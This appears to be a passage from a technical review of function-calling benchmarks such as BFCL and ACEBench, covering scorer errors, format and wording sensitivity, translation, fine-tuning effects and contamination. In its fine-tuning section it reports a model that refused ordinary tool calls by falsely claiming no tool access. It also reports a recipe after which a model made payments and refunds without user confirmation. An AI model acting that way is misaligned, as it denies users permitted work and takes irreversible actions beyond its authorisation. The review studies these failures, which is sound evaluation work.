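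These results are limited evidence about single-turn scoring because the rule-based scorer in *AgentJudgeBench* compares parameter names but not their values. The study therefore does not show how often judges miss a wrong date or city. A person who reviewed 120 hard tasks agreed with the scorer on 92.7% of marks overall but only 82.5% of parameter marks, because the scorer wrongly penalised extra parameters that the schema allowed. BFCL's scorer similarly rejects any parameter that the reference answer does not mention.

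Judges can also reject correct calls because they check for the wrong things. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, had a second model review GPT-4o's calls on BFCL's single-turn questions and flag calls for revision before the final answer. At first, the reviewer often marked valid calls as incomplete because they lacked a result or an explanation for the user. This caused unnecessary rounds of review in 23% of cases, and a clearer instruction reduced that to 8%.

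Ta and colleagues report that their best reviewer corrected 36.8% of GPT-4o's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct answers. These rates do not fit the paper's accuracy figures. GPT-4o started with 90.9% of its calls correct, so such a reviewer would have lowered its score by about 7 points, but the score rose to 91.8%. The reported correction and spoiling rates may cover only the cases in which the reviewer asked for a change. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. An early version of the reviewer made little difference to simple questions (up 0.4 points) or multiple questions (up 0.2), but helped more with irrelevance questions (up 4.7).

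FC-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, may be too easy. The benchmark, which IBM researchers introduced in *ToolRM* (2025), has 1,500 pairs of right and wrong calls based on BFCL's single-turn questions. The right calls are BFCL's reference answers, so any mistakes in those answers carry over. The wrong calls come from 25 models of very different sizes. Another paper also called *ToolRM* (2025) argues that strong judges can spot these wrong calls too easily. A high score on FC-RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that a judge can detect subtle mistakes.

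A model judge can also be inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, which uses a model as the judge, 23 times with the same setup, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the tested model, which answered the tasks again each time, but the software also generated new marking criteria for each run. BFCL's scorer always gives the same call the same verdict.

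The audit's experts disagreed with 30.5% of verdicts on LiveMCPBench and 13.5% on MCP-Atlas, both of which use a model to judge answers. The 20% for BFCL, which uses a rule-based scorer, lies between these figures, so the audit does not show that model judges are always worse than fixed rules. Because the tasks differ, the figures do not separate the effect of the scoring method from the difficulty of judging each benchmark's answers.

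For single-turn calls, a sensible compromise is to keep the fixed scorer and have people review the calls it rejects. At the audit's rate of 10.8 minutes per task, one person would need about 67 hours to review GPT-5.3-chat's 373 failures, though probably much less because single calls are shorter. A language model could sort the rejections so that reviewers see the most doubtful ones first. Reviewers should also check a random sample of accepted calls, since reviewing failures alone can only raise a score.

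## Controlled changes: same task, different wording, format or tool list

Human reviewers can check a scorer's verdicts, but only on the calls a model wrote. Another way to find out what a score depends on is to keep the task the same, change one thing that should not matter, and test the model again. For example, the right answer to the die question stays the same if the user writes "chance" instead of "odds", if the application also offers a currency converter, or if the model has to write its call in Python instead of JSON. If the score changes, it depends partly on the wording, tool list or format.

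A drop can have two causes:

drop in score = extra model mistakes + extra correct calls that the scorer rejects

Rewording a request can lower a model's score in two ways. The model may choose the wrong function, which is a model error, or it may write a correct value in a form that the reference answer doesn't list, which is a scoring error. Many studies report only the total drop, so the share due to each type of error is often a rough estimate.

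### JSON calls and Python scripts

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (August 2026) compares two ways of writing function calls, testing 14 models on 309 single-turn questions from BFCL version 4. In one condition, the models used the provider's tool-calling interface and returned JSON. In the other, they saw each function as a short piece of Python code and wrote a script that made the calls. The functions only returned the values they received, and the scorer read the calls from the script's output.

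| Model | JSON (%) | Script (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | +10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | +6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | −19.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | −24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | −26.9 |

Eleven of the 14 models did as well or better with scripts. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 33 more questions correctly. Some of the other gains could be due to chance, such as Claude Sonnet 5's gain of five questions.

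The three models that did worse all wrote `\n`, the code for a line break, as two ordinary characters where a script needed a new line. Python then stopped with a syntax error, and the question scored zero even if the function and values were right. The prompt warned against this, so it is a model mistake, but it has little to do with understanding the request. Because of this error, the average for all 14 models fell from 78.6% to 77.0%, while the average for the other 11 rose from 78.0% to 82.3%.

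The gains are harder to explain because the models both saw the functions and wrote the calls differently, and either change could have helped. A change in scoring rules cannot account for the gains, since *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* uses its own scorer, which ignores capital letters and punctuation, in both conditions. Live multiple questions improved most, from 73.1% to 83.0% on average. The paper does not show whether the models chose better functions on these questions or wrote the values in a form the scorer was more likely to accept.

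The format can also limit how many calls a model makes. In a separate test with synthetic questions, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every JSON call when a question needed up to 70. Its score fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100, while its score with scripts stayed perfect. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote all 100 calls in JSON. This limit probably doesn't affect BFCL scores, since the benchmark's parallel requests are short, but it could matter in an application that looks up a long list of items.

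### One key name

A much smaller difference in format can also change the score. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (Chen, Chen and Kong, 2026) examines whether "skills" help models choose better calls or just teach them the expected format. Skills are written instructions that a language model extracts from successful answers, and developers add them to the prompt to try to improve later answers.

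They used 300 BFCL questions and their own version of the scoring, which expected JSON with the keys `name` and `arguments`. A call that put the right function under `function_name` failed, even if everything else was correct. They then compared a skill with a short instruction that described only the format:

| Model | Nothing added (%) | Format instruction (%) | Skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 79.3 | 69.3 |
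| Qwen3-14B | 64.3 | 79.3 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7 | 69.7 | 66.3 |

The format instruction explained the format but gave no advice on the task. It raised the two smaller models' scores by 21.3 and 15.0 points but lowered the largest model's score by 8 points.

To separate key-name errors from other mistakes, the researchers rescored the same outputs, treating the different names for the function key as equivalent. With the skill, Qwen3-14B got 48 questions wrong that it had got right without it. In 35 of those, its answer was correct except for the key name.

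The second scoring, which treats the key names as equivalent, can also turn an apparent improvement into a decline. A longer prompt about the JSON format raised Qwen3-4B's strict score from 42.0% to 62.3% but lowered its lenient score by 9 points. The lenient score can't be lower than the strict one, so it must have been at least 71.3% with the original prompt. The key name alone therefore accounted for at least 29 of the 58 points the model originally lost. The longer prompt fixed that problem but made the rest of the model's calls slightly worse.

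Some drops are real under either method. The longer prompt cost Qwen3-32B 17 points whether or not the scorer was strict about the key.

These figures come from the researchers' own JSON test, so they do not measure how often the leaderboard rejects a correct call. Chen, Chen and Kong also ran BFCL's official prompt and scorer on 1,040 non-live questions. In that test, skills gave no reliable advantage to the main Qwen and Llama models they checked, although a small Gemma model still benefited.

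### Notations for tool descriptions

The leaderboard reports BFCL version 4's format-sensitivity results separately and leaves them out of the overall score. EvalScope doesn't report format sensitivity, because none of its 22 BFCL subsets tests for it.

Kutschka and Geiger's May 2026 study shows how large the effect of notation can be. They compared JSON with TOON and TRON, two more compact notations that developers use to reduce the text a model has to process. TOON replaces most brackets and quotation marks with indentation and table-like rows. TRON defines a repeated structure once and refers back to it. They used prompt mode throughout because providers' tool-calling interfaces accept only JSON.

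In their first experiment, they changed the notation of the function descriptions, but the models still wrote their calls in JSON. These are the results on BFCL's non-live questions:

| Model | JSON (%) | TOON (%) | TRON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93.0 | 90.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 93.3 | 63.1 | 49.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 88.8 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 85.5 | 81.5 | 76.9 |
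| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 82.7 | 51.1 | 42.3 |

*Notation Matters* reports as its main result that TRON stays within 14 points of JSON on average over four benchmarks. On one of them, BFCL, Qwen3-32B without reasoning lost almost 44 points with TRON. On some of the others, the models scored below 10% even with JSON, so their scores could not fall much.

Most of these drops are probably model mistakes. The reference answers did not change, and the models were still supposed to write JSON, so a correct city or date should still have matched. The models may have misread the functions or copied the new notation into their replies, which the parser would reject. The published scores do not separate these two problems. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering almost removed the drop with TOON but not with TRON.

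Neither TOON nor TRON was consistently harder. Mistral-Small-24B lost 36 points with TOON and 6 with TRON, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning did much worse with TRON. A leaderboard using TOON would therefore rank these models differently from one using TRON.

In the second experiment, the models also had to write their calls in the new notation. Scores on parallel and parallel multiple questions fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. Kutschka and Geiger attribute the drop to training, in which models have seen far more tool calls in JSON than in either alternative.

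Their trial runs also show how easily a parser can distort this kind of experiment. The strict parser rejected replies from two reasoning models because their reasoning came before the call, and replies from Llama-4-Scout because it put its answers inside code-block markers. The researchers fixed both problems before the main runs. Otherwise, whole sets of results would have been zero for reasons unrelated to the notation.

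Models may call tools more accurately in ordinary language than in JSON on some tasks. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and colleagues, 2025) replaced JSON calls with natural-language output and reported an 18.4-point gain in accuracy across 10 models. The tests did not use BFCL and covered only customer service and mental health. The method also separated the choice of tool from the rest of the reply, which could account for some of the gain.

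### Gaps between native and prompt mode

The size of the gap between native and prompt mode depends heavily on the model, as the *MCPVerse* results for Claude and Qwen3 showed.

*Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues, 2026) compared native and prompt mode on BFCL with two Qwen3 models. Testing 14 categories in eight combinations of English and Arabic gave 224 pairs of scores. Native mode scored higher in 117 pairs and prompt mode in 90, but the difference was not statistically significant. These counts don't show the size of each gap, and four of the categories were multi-turn.

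Sassella and colleagues call native tool-calling ability "decisive" for success on BFCL. This claim compares models, not the two modes. A model trained to call tools may do well in both modes, as the Qwen3 results suggest.

### Rephrased requests

When researchers reword a request, much of the resulting drop can come from the scorer. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, took 200 single-turn BFCL questions, probably the whole non-live multiple category, and had a language model rephrase them without changing their meaning. In a separate test, they kept the original wording and added functions similar to the right one:

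| Model | Original (%) | Rephrased (%) | Similar functions added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 |

The paper covers nine models. Its scores for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini are identical, but it gives different percentage changes for the two, so one set of scores is probably a copying mistake. Across the eight models other than Claude 3.5 Haiku, rephrasing lowered the score by about 14 points on average.

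One original question is about the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days. The reference answer lists three acceptable locations: "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The rephrased question uses "Miami,FL", so the models wrote "Miami, FL" and failed. A call with "FL" alone would have passed, even though it covers the whole state.

Between 70% and 90% of the errors on rephrased questions were mismatched values like this one. If all those values were acceptable and the same share applies to the 14-point drop, the models' own mistakes would account for only 1 to 4 points of it. The figure could be higher, because some of the mismatched values may have been wrong. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor blame the scoring for most of the failures but do not report how many of the values were acceptable.

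The rephrasing could also have changed the meaning of a few requests. One of the researchers checked 50 and found no problems, but with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

In this experiment, models passed the Miami question more easily when the user's wording was already on the list of accepted answers. The high scores on the original questions may therefore depend partly on models copying the user's wording, and users who write "Miami, FL" will not always match that list.

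*BFCL Audio*, a set of about 6,200 spoken tasks, adds background noise, accents and stumbles. Even the best system's results fell by about 10%. More of this drop likely reflects real errors, because a system that mistakes "Austin" for "Boston" will book the wrong flight.

### Translated requests

Translating a request changes every word of it and can also change the values a model writes. Kubrak and colleagues translated BFCL into Arabic and tested five open models, separately varying the language of the request, the function descriptions and the system prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 5–10% when the request was in Arabic. Across 392 comparisons, accuracy was higher with the English request in 350 and with the Arabic request in 10.

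The language of the function descriptions affected performance almost as often. Performance was better with English descriptions in 322 comparisons and with Arabic ones in 37. The language of the system prompt had a smaller effect. Performance was usually worst when both the request and the functions were in Arabic, which suggests matching the two languages did not help.

It is unclear how much of this is model error. If an Arabic request mentions Miami and the model writes the city's name in Arabic, AST matching will reject it unless the reference answer includes the Arabic spelling. Kubrak and colleagues kept BFCL's scoring method and acknowledge that it may not capture whether Arabic values have the right meaning. They also relied mostly on automatic translation, so some requests may have become less clear.

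Two other studies suggest that the language of the parameter values causes many of the failures. *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) tested requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. Models often understood the request and chose the right tool but wrote the value in the user's language. In one analysis of calls with the right function but wrong values, *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025) attributed 38.2% of the errors to a difference in language between the call and the expected answer.

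Whether such a value is wrong depends on the function. A weather service that recognises only English city names would reject a name in Hindi, so passing one is an error. But if the user asks to send a friend a message, the text should normally stay in the user's language, and a reference answer that requires English would mark a correct call as wrong. BFCL's own live set has the reverse problem in the washing-machine question, where an English request requires a Korean command.

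*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. Its researchers extended a function-calling benchmark, which they call BFC, to Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Hindi. They translated the values that came from the user but left function names, identifiers and fixed formats unchanged. They also compared natural-language values by meaning, supplied missing results from earlier calls and removed six ambiguous turns. Together these changes raised the measured match rate by 4 to 7 points. Only part of that gain comes from comparing meanings, so the gain does not measure what share of correct values exact matching had rejected.

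Better scoring would probably not remove the whole language gap. Luo and colleagues tried several ways to help models write values in the right language. These greatly reduced the errors, but none brought performance back to the English level.

### Longer tool lists and different names

In Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's second test, the average tool list grew from 2.7 functions to 5.6. Scores fell by about 3.5 points on average, with drops ranging from 1 point for Qwen2.5-72B to 7.5 for Granite-3.1-8B. The requests did not change, so the scorer was less likely to reject a correct value than in the rephrasing test. The errors included choosing the wrong function, filling in the wrong values and making two calls instead of one.

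Some failures are debatable even here. One question asks for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League. With the longer list, a model requested the full league table instead of using the function for a single team's ranking. The table would still give the user the answer. The researchers filtered out new functions that did the same job as the original, but not ones like this, which do a different job and can still answer the question.

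Unrelated functions seem to be easier to ignore. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* used 31 live questions to compare a list of only the necessary functions with a list of 128 that included functions from unrelated subjects. With JSON calls, the average score fell by 2.3 points, which is equivalent to less than one question. Changes for individual models ranged from three fewer correct answers to two more. With so few questions, this shows only that long lists did not cause a large general decline.

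When models wrote scripts, their average score rose by 5.5 points as the list grew to 128 functions. GPT-5.4-mini went from 45.2% to 80.6%. The researchers suggest that the extra context helped models identify the right function, but adding unrelated functions should make that harder. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4o gained the most, and both had the line-break fault, so the longer prompt may have changed how they laid out their scripts.

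How an application delivers a long list of functions can matter more than the list's length. In a third condition, models had to look up functions in files. With 128 functions, every model did worse, and the average score fell by 32 points.

There is less direct evidence about function names, another surface feature. *Hammer* (2024) trained small models with function masking, which hides names so that a model has to rely on the descriptions, and then tested them on BFCL. A good score with BFCL's usual names does not show how much the model's score would drop if those names changed. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor mention earlier work that replaced names with arbitrary ones, but they consider this less realistic because developers control their function names.

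Kubrak and colleagues come closest to testing renaming on BFCL, because they translated function and parameter names as well as descriptions. They do not mention changing the names in the reference answers. If they left those in English, a model that correctly copied an Arabic name would be marked wrong, and part of the advantage of English functions would come from the scoring.

### Choosing a fair format

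These experiments show that scores depend on surface features, but they cannot show which format gives the fairest score. A format instruction that helps on one benchmark can hurt on another. Chen, Chen and Kong added their BFCL-style JSON instruction to questions from API-Bank, which requires calls in square brackets. Scores fell by 19.4 to 54.8 points because the models followed the JSON instruction.

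Using one format for every model gives them all the same task, but it favours models trained on that format. Letting each model use its best format removes that bias, but it rewards developers who try more formats, since the highest of several scores is partly luck.

For a developer choosing a model, the relevant score is the native-mode one if the application will use the provider's tool-calling interface, and the prompt-mode one if it will put its functions in the prompt. For researchers who want to claim that a new method improves function calling, Chen, Chen and Kong recommend comparing the method with a prompt that only explains the format, and scoring the same outputs again with equivalent key names accepted.

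## Fine-tuned models and models that never call: high scores without the ability

Researchers can also keep the questions the same and change the model. Extra training can raise one BFCL score while lowering another, and a model can get full marks in one category because it never makes a readable call.

### Full marks for making no calls

*Small agents should know what their tools do* tested Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, on BFCL version 4. The official software found no function call in any of the model's replies, so the model scored 0% in every category that needs a call. It scored 100% on irrelevance because BFCL treats a reply without a readable call as a correct decision not to call.

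Irrelevance makes up 10% of version 4's overall score, so a model that never calls anything would get 10 points out of 100 even if it failed everything else. That is a third of the 30 points available for single-turn questions. Its irrelevance score would also be higher than those of GLM-4.6 and GPT-5.2. Other averages can give irrelevance more weight. Phi-4-mini gets 25% on the study's own four-column average because irrelevance is one of the four columns.

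Phi-4-mini was often trying to make a call. About 86% of its replies were prose, typically with the call in a block of Python code. The rest contained JSON without the required tags, or calls with a doubled opening tag. The researchers scored the same replies again with a more tolerant parser:

| Category | Official parser (%) | Tolerant parser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live calls | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| Live calls | 0.0 | 39.2 |
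| Non-live irrelevance | 100.0 | 87.5 |

The non-live irrelevance category has 240 questions, so 30 of the model's "correct" refusals were attempts to call a function that did not fit the question. The official scores understated the model's ability to write calls and overstated its judgement about when to avoid them.

A model that never calls a function would fail all of BFCL's relevance questions, but these do not count towards the final score. They are also a weak check on models that call too rarely. In the same study, one trained version of Qwen3-4B made no call on 374 of the 400 simple Python questions but passed 10 of the 16 relevance questions, compared with 14 before training. How often a model makes no call on questions that need one is a much better check.

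### Training a model to refuse

That version of Qwen3-4B had accidentally learned to refuse. The researchers wanted to teach the model to use tools efficiently and to ask before taking irreversible actions. They trained a small set of added weights on about 6,000 examples of simulated office work and 15,000 examples from public tool-use datasets. The trained model solved 99.4% of new office tasks of the same kinds, but its non-live score on BFCL fell from 88.0% to 31.4%.

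The model answered 374 Python questions without a call, and in 255 of those answers it said it had no access to the tool that the question offered. The researchers traced this to the public data, where about 780 examples contained stock phrases about missing tools or limited abilities. The model had apparently learned to use these phrases whenever a request involved a calculation.

Its non-live irrelevance score rose from 88.8% to 95.8%. Without the call scores beside it, that rise would look like better judgement.

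The researchers then removed 1,751 public examples that contained refusals and limited the number that began without a call. They also tried adding two kinds of example in which the model should decline: "missing tool" examples, which lacked the tool the request needed, and "near miss" examples, which had tools that matched the topic but could not do the job.

| Training data | Non-live calls (%) | Live calls (%) | Non-live irrelevance (%) | Live irrelevance (%) | Single-turn points (out of 30) |
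|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 88.0 | 76.2 | 88.8 | 81.1 | 24.9 |
| Unfiltered | 31.4 | 58.2 | 95.8 | 87.6 | 18.1 |
| Filtered | 84.8 | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 23.6 |
| Filtered, with missing tools | 87.0 | 77.7 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 23.5 |
| Filtered, with near misses | 86.7 | 77.9 | 89.6 | 77.6 | 24.8 |

The last column applies version 4's weights to the single-turn scores, and none of these recipes improved on the original model there. The study reports a higher average for the near-miss recipe than for the original model (70.0 versus 68.7), but that average includes multi-turn tasks, where the recipe scored higher, and omits live irrelevance, where it scored lower.

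Filtering restored most of the call scores but made the model call functions too often. The version trained on filtered data corrected 157 of the original model's mistakes on single-turn questions but made 272 new ones. Half of the new mistakes were calls on irrelevance questions.

### Calling a function that matches only the topic

When the model called a function it shouldn't have, it usually chose the one closest to the request's topic and made up any missing values. It called a function for the internal rate of return when asked for the external rate, and used a mortgage calculator for a compound interest question. When a user asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait, it passed "Lion" as the identifier of a genetic variant.

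The training data explains this fairly well. Every public example left after filtering contained a call. Some of the office tasks needed no call, but none of those included a tool that only looked suitable. The model could therefore learn to always call a function that was on the right topic.

The missing-tool examples did not correct this. They taught the model to decline when no tool looked suitable, but BFCL's irrelevance questions usually offer a function with a plausible name. The live irrelevance score fell from 74.4% to 66.4%, and it had been 81.1% before any of this training. Because the new examples paired refusals only with an obvious gap in the tool list, they may even have strengthened the model's habit of calling any tool that looks suitable.

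To make the near-miss examples, the researchers took public requests that had led to a call and replaced all the original tools with one to three others on a similar topic. They kept the cases in which the original model declined and added 1,500 of them to the training data. The non-live irrelevance score rose from 75.0% to 89.6%, about the same as the original model's.

But the recipe made the model less careful in a simulated online shop that was not part of its training. Across 547 tasks, the model made 64 payments, cancellations or refunds without the user's confirmation, compared with 24 after training on the filtered data alone and 7 for the original model. The recipe with the best BFCL average did worst of all those tested on this measure, which BFCL's single-turn questions do not cover.

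In a further experiment, the researchers took the model trained on filtered data and trained it to avoid stock refusals. Its live score rose to 79.4%, the highest in the study, while its non-live irrelevance score fell to 36.2%. Much of the change in both scores probably came from the model calling functions more often. If a paper reported only the live score, this model would appear to be the best.

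Fine-tuning can also teach real skills. Phi-4-mini's non-live score rose from 0% to 74.5% after training on the filtered data. About a third of that gain came from format, since 24.7% of its answers were already correct before training when scored with the tolerant parser. The model also learned to write several calls when a request needed them. Its score on parallel questions rose from 12.0% before training, with the tolerant parser, to 78.0% after.

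The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did worse with the same recipe, which lowered its live irrelevance score from 73.4% to 23.8% and its live call score from 74.5% to 67.1%. The researchers trained each main recipe only once, and all their models had four billion parameters or fewer, so larger models might respond differently.

### Function-calling models on ACEBench

Several models that developers had trained for function calling did well on ACEBench's Normal questions and almost completely failed the Special ones, in which the request has a problem that the model must report. For the two languages combined, Watt-Tool-8B scored 75.6% on Normal and 6.0% on Special, while xLAM-7B-r scored 33.7% and 2.7%. The scores by language, from *ACEBench* and its project page, show more variation:

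| Model | Normal, English (%) | Normal, Chinese (%) | Special, English (%) | Special, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained for function calling* | | | | |
| LoopTool-8B | 78.0 | – | 80.7 | – |
| ToolACE-8B | – | 78.2 | – | 1.3 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 74.8 | 76.3 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 62.9 | 62.7 | 3.3 | 26.0 |
| xLAM-7B-r | 48.7 | 18.7 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| *General models* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.8 | 75.9 | 49.3 | 44.7 |
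| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.1 | 45.0 | 15.3 | 26.7 |

ToolACE-8B is the clearest case of a model with a high BFCL score and a very low Special score. *ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that it scored 84.67% on BFCL, just above the 83.25% for a 2023 version of GPT-4. On ACEBench's Chinese questions, ToolACE-8B scored 1.3% on Special, while a 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 91.3%. The BFCL figures predate version 4, so they are not comparable with current overall scores.

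ToolACE-8B is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the ToolACE data, according to *ToLeaP* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025). On the Chinese questions, ToolACE-8B scored 33 points higher than the original Llama model on Normal, but it got only 2 of the 150 Special questions right, while Llama got 40.

Papers that test trained models on only part of ACEBench, as *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* and *ToolLoop* do, can easily miss a loss like this.

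### Why the Special scores are so low

The ACEBench team attributes the low scores to a loss of generalisation, saying that training on a narrow set of tasks made the models worse at following other instructions. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* cites the scores of Watt-Tool-8B and xLAM-7B-r as confirmation, but it reuses the original results, so it adds no independent evidence.

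Alternatively, the models may have noticed the problems but not reported them in the required words. The error counts cannot rule this out, because *ACEBench* counts replies that do not follow the prompt's format for reporting a problem as failures to detect it.

The models may also have learned to call a function regardless of the request, as Qwen3-4B did after training on the filtered data. This explanation fits an ACEBench example in which a model chose a sort order for a list of cities instead of reporting that the user had not given one.

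LoopTool-8B scored about the same on Special as on Normal, which suggests that training for function calling doesn't always damage performance on faulty requests. Its starting model may have been better, or its training data may have included more examples of when to decline.

Hammer2.1-7B doesn't seem to have lost the ability completely, because it could clearly spot and report some faulty requests. It got about 39 of the 150 Special questions right in Chinese but only 5 in English, while its Normal scores were almost identical in the two languages. If most of its training examples were in English, its tendency to call functions might be stronger in English, though the ACEBench results don't test this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also did better on Special in Chinese, so the wording of the questions or prompts may account for part of the gap.

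The irrelevant requests partly test the format explanation, because for them the model only has to copy one fixed sentence instead of filling in a template.

| Model | Missing parameter (%) | Wrong format (%) | Irrelevant request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt-Tool-8B | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| xLAM-7B-r | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 36 | 79 |

Watt-Tool-8B and xLAM-7B-r still failed at least 90% of the irrelevant requests, so trouble filling in the templates cannot be the main cause. They could have declined in words other than the fixed sentence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, also did badly on this part, scoring only slightly better than Watt-Tool-8B.

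Some evidence does suggest a loss of generalisation. ACEBench's preference questions, which come with a user profile, require an ordinary call, so scores on them don't depend on the fixed sentences. *ToolLoop* reports that APIGen-4B, which was trained on function-calling data, scored 8 points higher than its starting model on atom questions but 10 points lower on preference questions. There are 50 preference questions in each language, so that drop is only five answers. xLAM-7B-r got none of the preference questions right in either language.

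Results on RoTBench, another tool-use benchmark, are mixed. Chen, Song and colleagues found that watt-tool-70B, a larger model from the same series as Watt-Tool-8B, chose the right tool only 9.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A model that size should be able to choose a tool, so watt-tool-70B may well have answered in a format that RoTBench did not accept. ToolACE-8B also chose the right tool less often than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (41.0% against 64.8%) but filled in the values correctly more often (27.6% against 17.1%).

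A learned habit of calling functions seems the most likely main cause of the low ACEBench scores of models like ToolACE-8B and Watt-Tool-8B, with ACEBench's strict wording requirement making the scores look worse. Checking this would require counting how many of the failed replies contain a call and how many contain a reasonable question or refusal. BFCL's irrelevance scores for the same models would also help, because BFCL accepts any wording. Watt-Tool-8B's 6.0% reliably measures how often it gave the reply ACEBench requires, but it is a poor measure of how often the model detected a problem.

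### Contamination and training to the test

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test questions. If it was trained on the die question and its answer, it could reproduce `n=20, k=5, p=0.6` without working out which number belongs to which parameter.

This could happen with either benchmark. BFCL's questions and reference answers are public, and the *ACEBench* project page shows that the benchmark's repository contains its questions and reference answers in both languages.

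Models could have seen the test questions, but that possibility is not evidence that any particular model did. Direct evidence would be a copy of a test question in a model's training data, or a model that could complete a reference answer given only its beginning. The training studies discussed here provide neither kind of evidence for BFCL or ACEBench. Outsiders often cannot search for copies because many developers do not publish their training data.

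Other signs of contamination are hard to interpret. Models do worse when researchers rephrase BFCL questions, as they would if they had memorised the originals, but much of that drop may come from the scorer. Models also do worse on live questions than on the older non-live ones, but the live questions are messier too.

A milder problem is training on data designed to resemble the test, as in the near-miss recipe. The researchers studied the model's mistakes on BFCL's irrelevance questions, then built training examples with the same feature. They used requests from other public datasets, so this was not contamination. The model improved at something users need, but its irrelevance score was no longer an independent test of the training method.

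ToolACE and ACEBench are similarly connected, because they created their functions in the same way. Liu and colleagues used an expanding tree of topics to create 26,507 functions for ToolACE's training data. ACEBench, which shares some researchers with ToolACE, used this approach for its test functions. ToolACE-8B may therefore have trained on functions more like ACEBench's than other models did, even if none of the test functions appeared in its training data. The published scores do not show how much this similarity helped on Normal questions, but it clearly did not help on Special ones.

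Similar training data can also teach a model the habits of the people who wrote the reference answers. In one live question from *Small agents should know what their tools do*, the user writes "Chi-town" and the expected value is "Chicago, IL". A model trained on data with the same convention would be more likely to add the state, which would raise its score even if the function worked just as well with "Chicago".

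Testing on a second benchmark can show whether a gain is specific to the first. ToolLoop-4B, trained on generated data, scored 84.0% on ACEBench's atom questions, up from 68.0% for its starting model, and also improved on single-turn questions. It had therefore learned more than BFCL's formatting. But the two benchmarks test similar skills on these questions, and the model's implied score on preference questions was 60%, below the starting model's 64%.

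### Generated and private test sets

Generating new questions for each test is one way to stop models from reusing memorised answers. A program could easily change the numbers in the die question and update the reference answer. But the wording and the function would stay the same, so a model could still do well by learning the pattern.

The office tasks in *Small agents should know what their tools do* show how much this matters. A program generated the tasks and their solutions, and the test tasks were separate from the training ones. The researchers tested the trained models on new tasks of familiar kinds, on a harder set that added unfamiliar kinds and distracting tools, and in the online shop:

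| Model after training on filtered data | Familiar office tasks (%) | Harder office tasks (%) | Online shop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.2 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.0 | 75.1 | 53.6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.0 | 64.8 | 35.4 |

All three models look equally good on the familiar tasks, although none had seen those exact tasks before. In the online shop, their scores differ by up to 47 points. A generated test therefore needs new kinds of task and new tools as well as new numbers, and people have to design the tasks and tools. This study's generator covered nine kinds of office task in its training domain and wrote requests from templates. A language model could vary the wording more, but then someone would have to check that the reference answers were still right, as ACEBench's experts did over three rounds.

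The other option is to keep the questions private. API-Bank paid its annotators roughly $8 per dialogue. At that rate, replacing BFCL's 2,501 call questions would cost about $20,000, though single requests should be cheaper to write than dialogues. Checking the answers and replacing the set once it leaked would add to the cost. Testing a model through its developer's servers also sends the developer the questions, so the organisers would need the developer to agree not to train on them.

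Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. Users have helped correct BFCL's questions and answers because they could read them, and outside researchers could not have re-scored its calls without the reference answers. A benchmark could keep its public questions and add a smaller private set of similar difficulty. If one model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, and other models did not, it would be reasonable to suspect contamination. The organisers could publish each private set when they replaced it so outsiders could check the answers, but scores from different sets would no longer be directly comparable.

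## Comparing models: ceilings, small samples and agreement with longer tasks

People mostly use benchmark scores to decide which of two models is better. A higher single-turn score is good evidence of that only if the questions are still hard enough to separate the models and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Even then, the model with the higher score may do worse on longer tasks.

### How much room is left at the top

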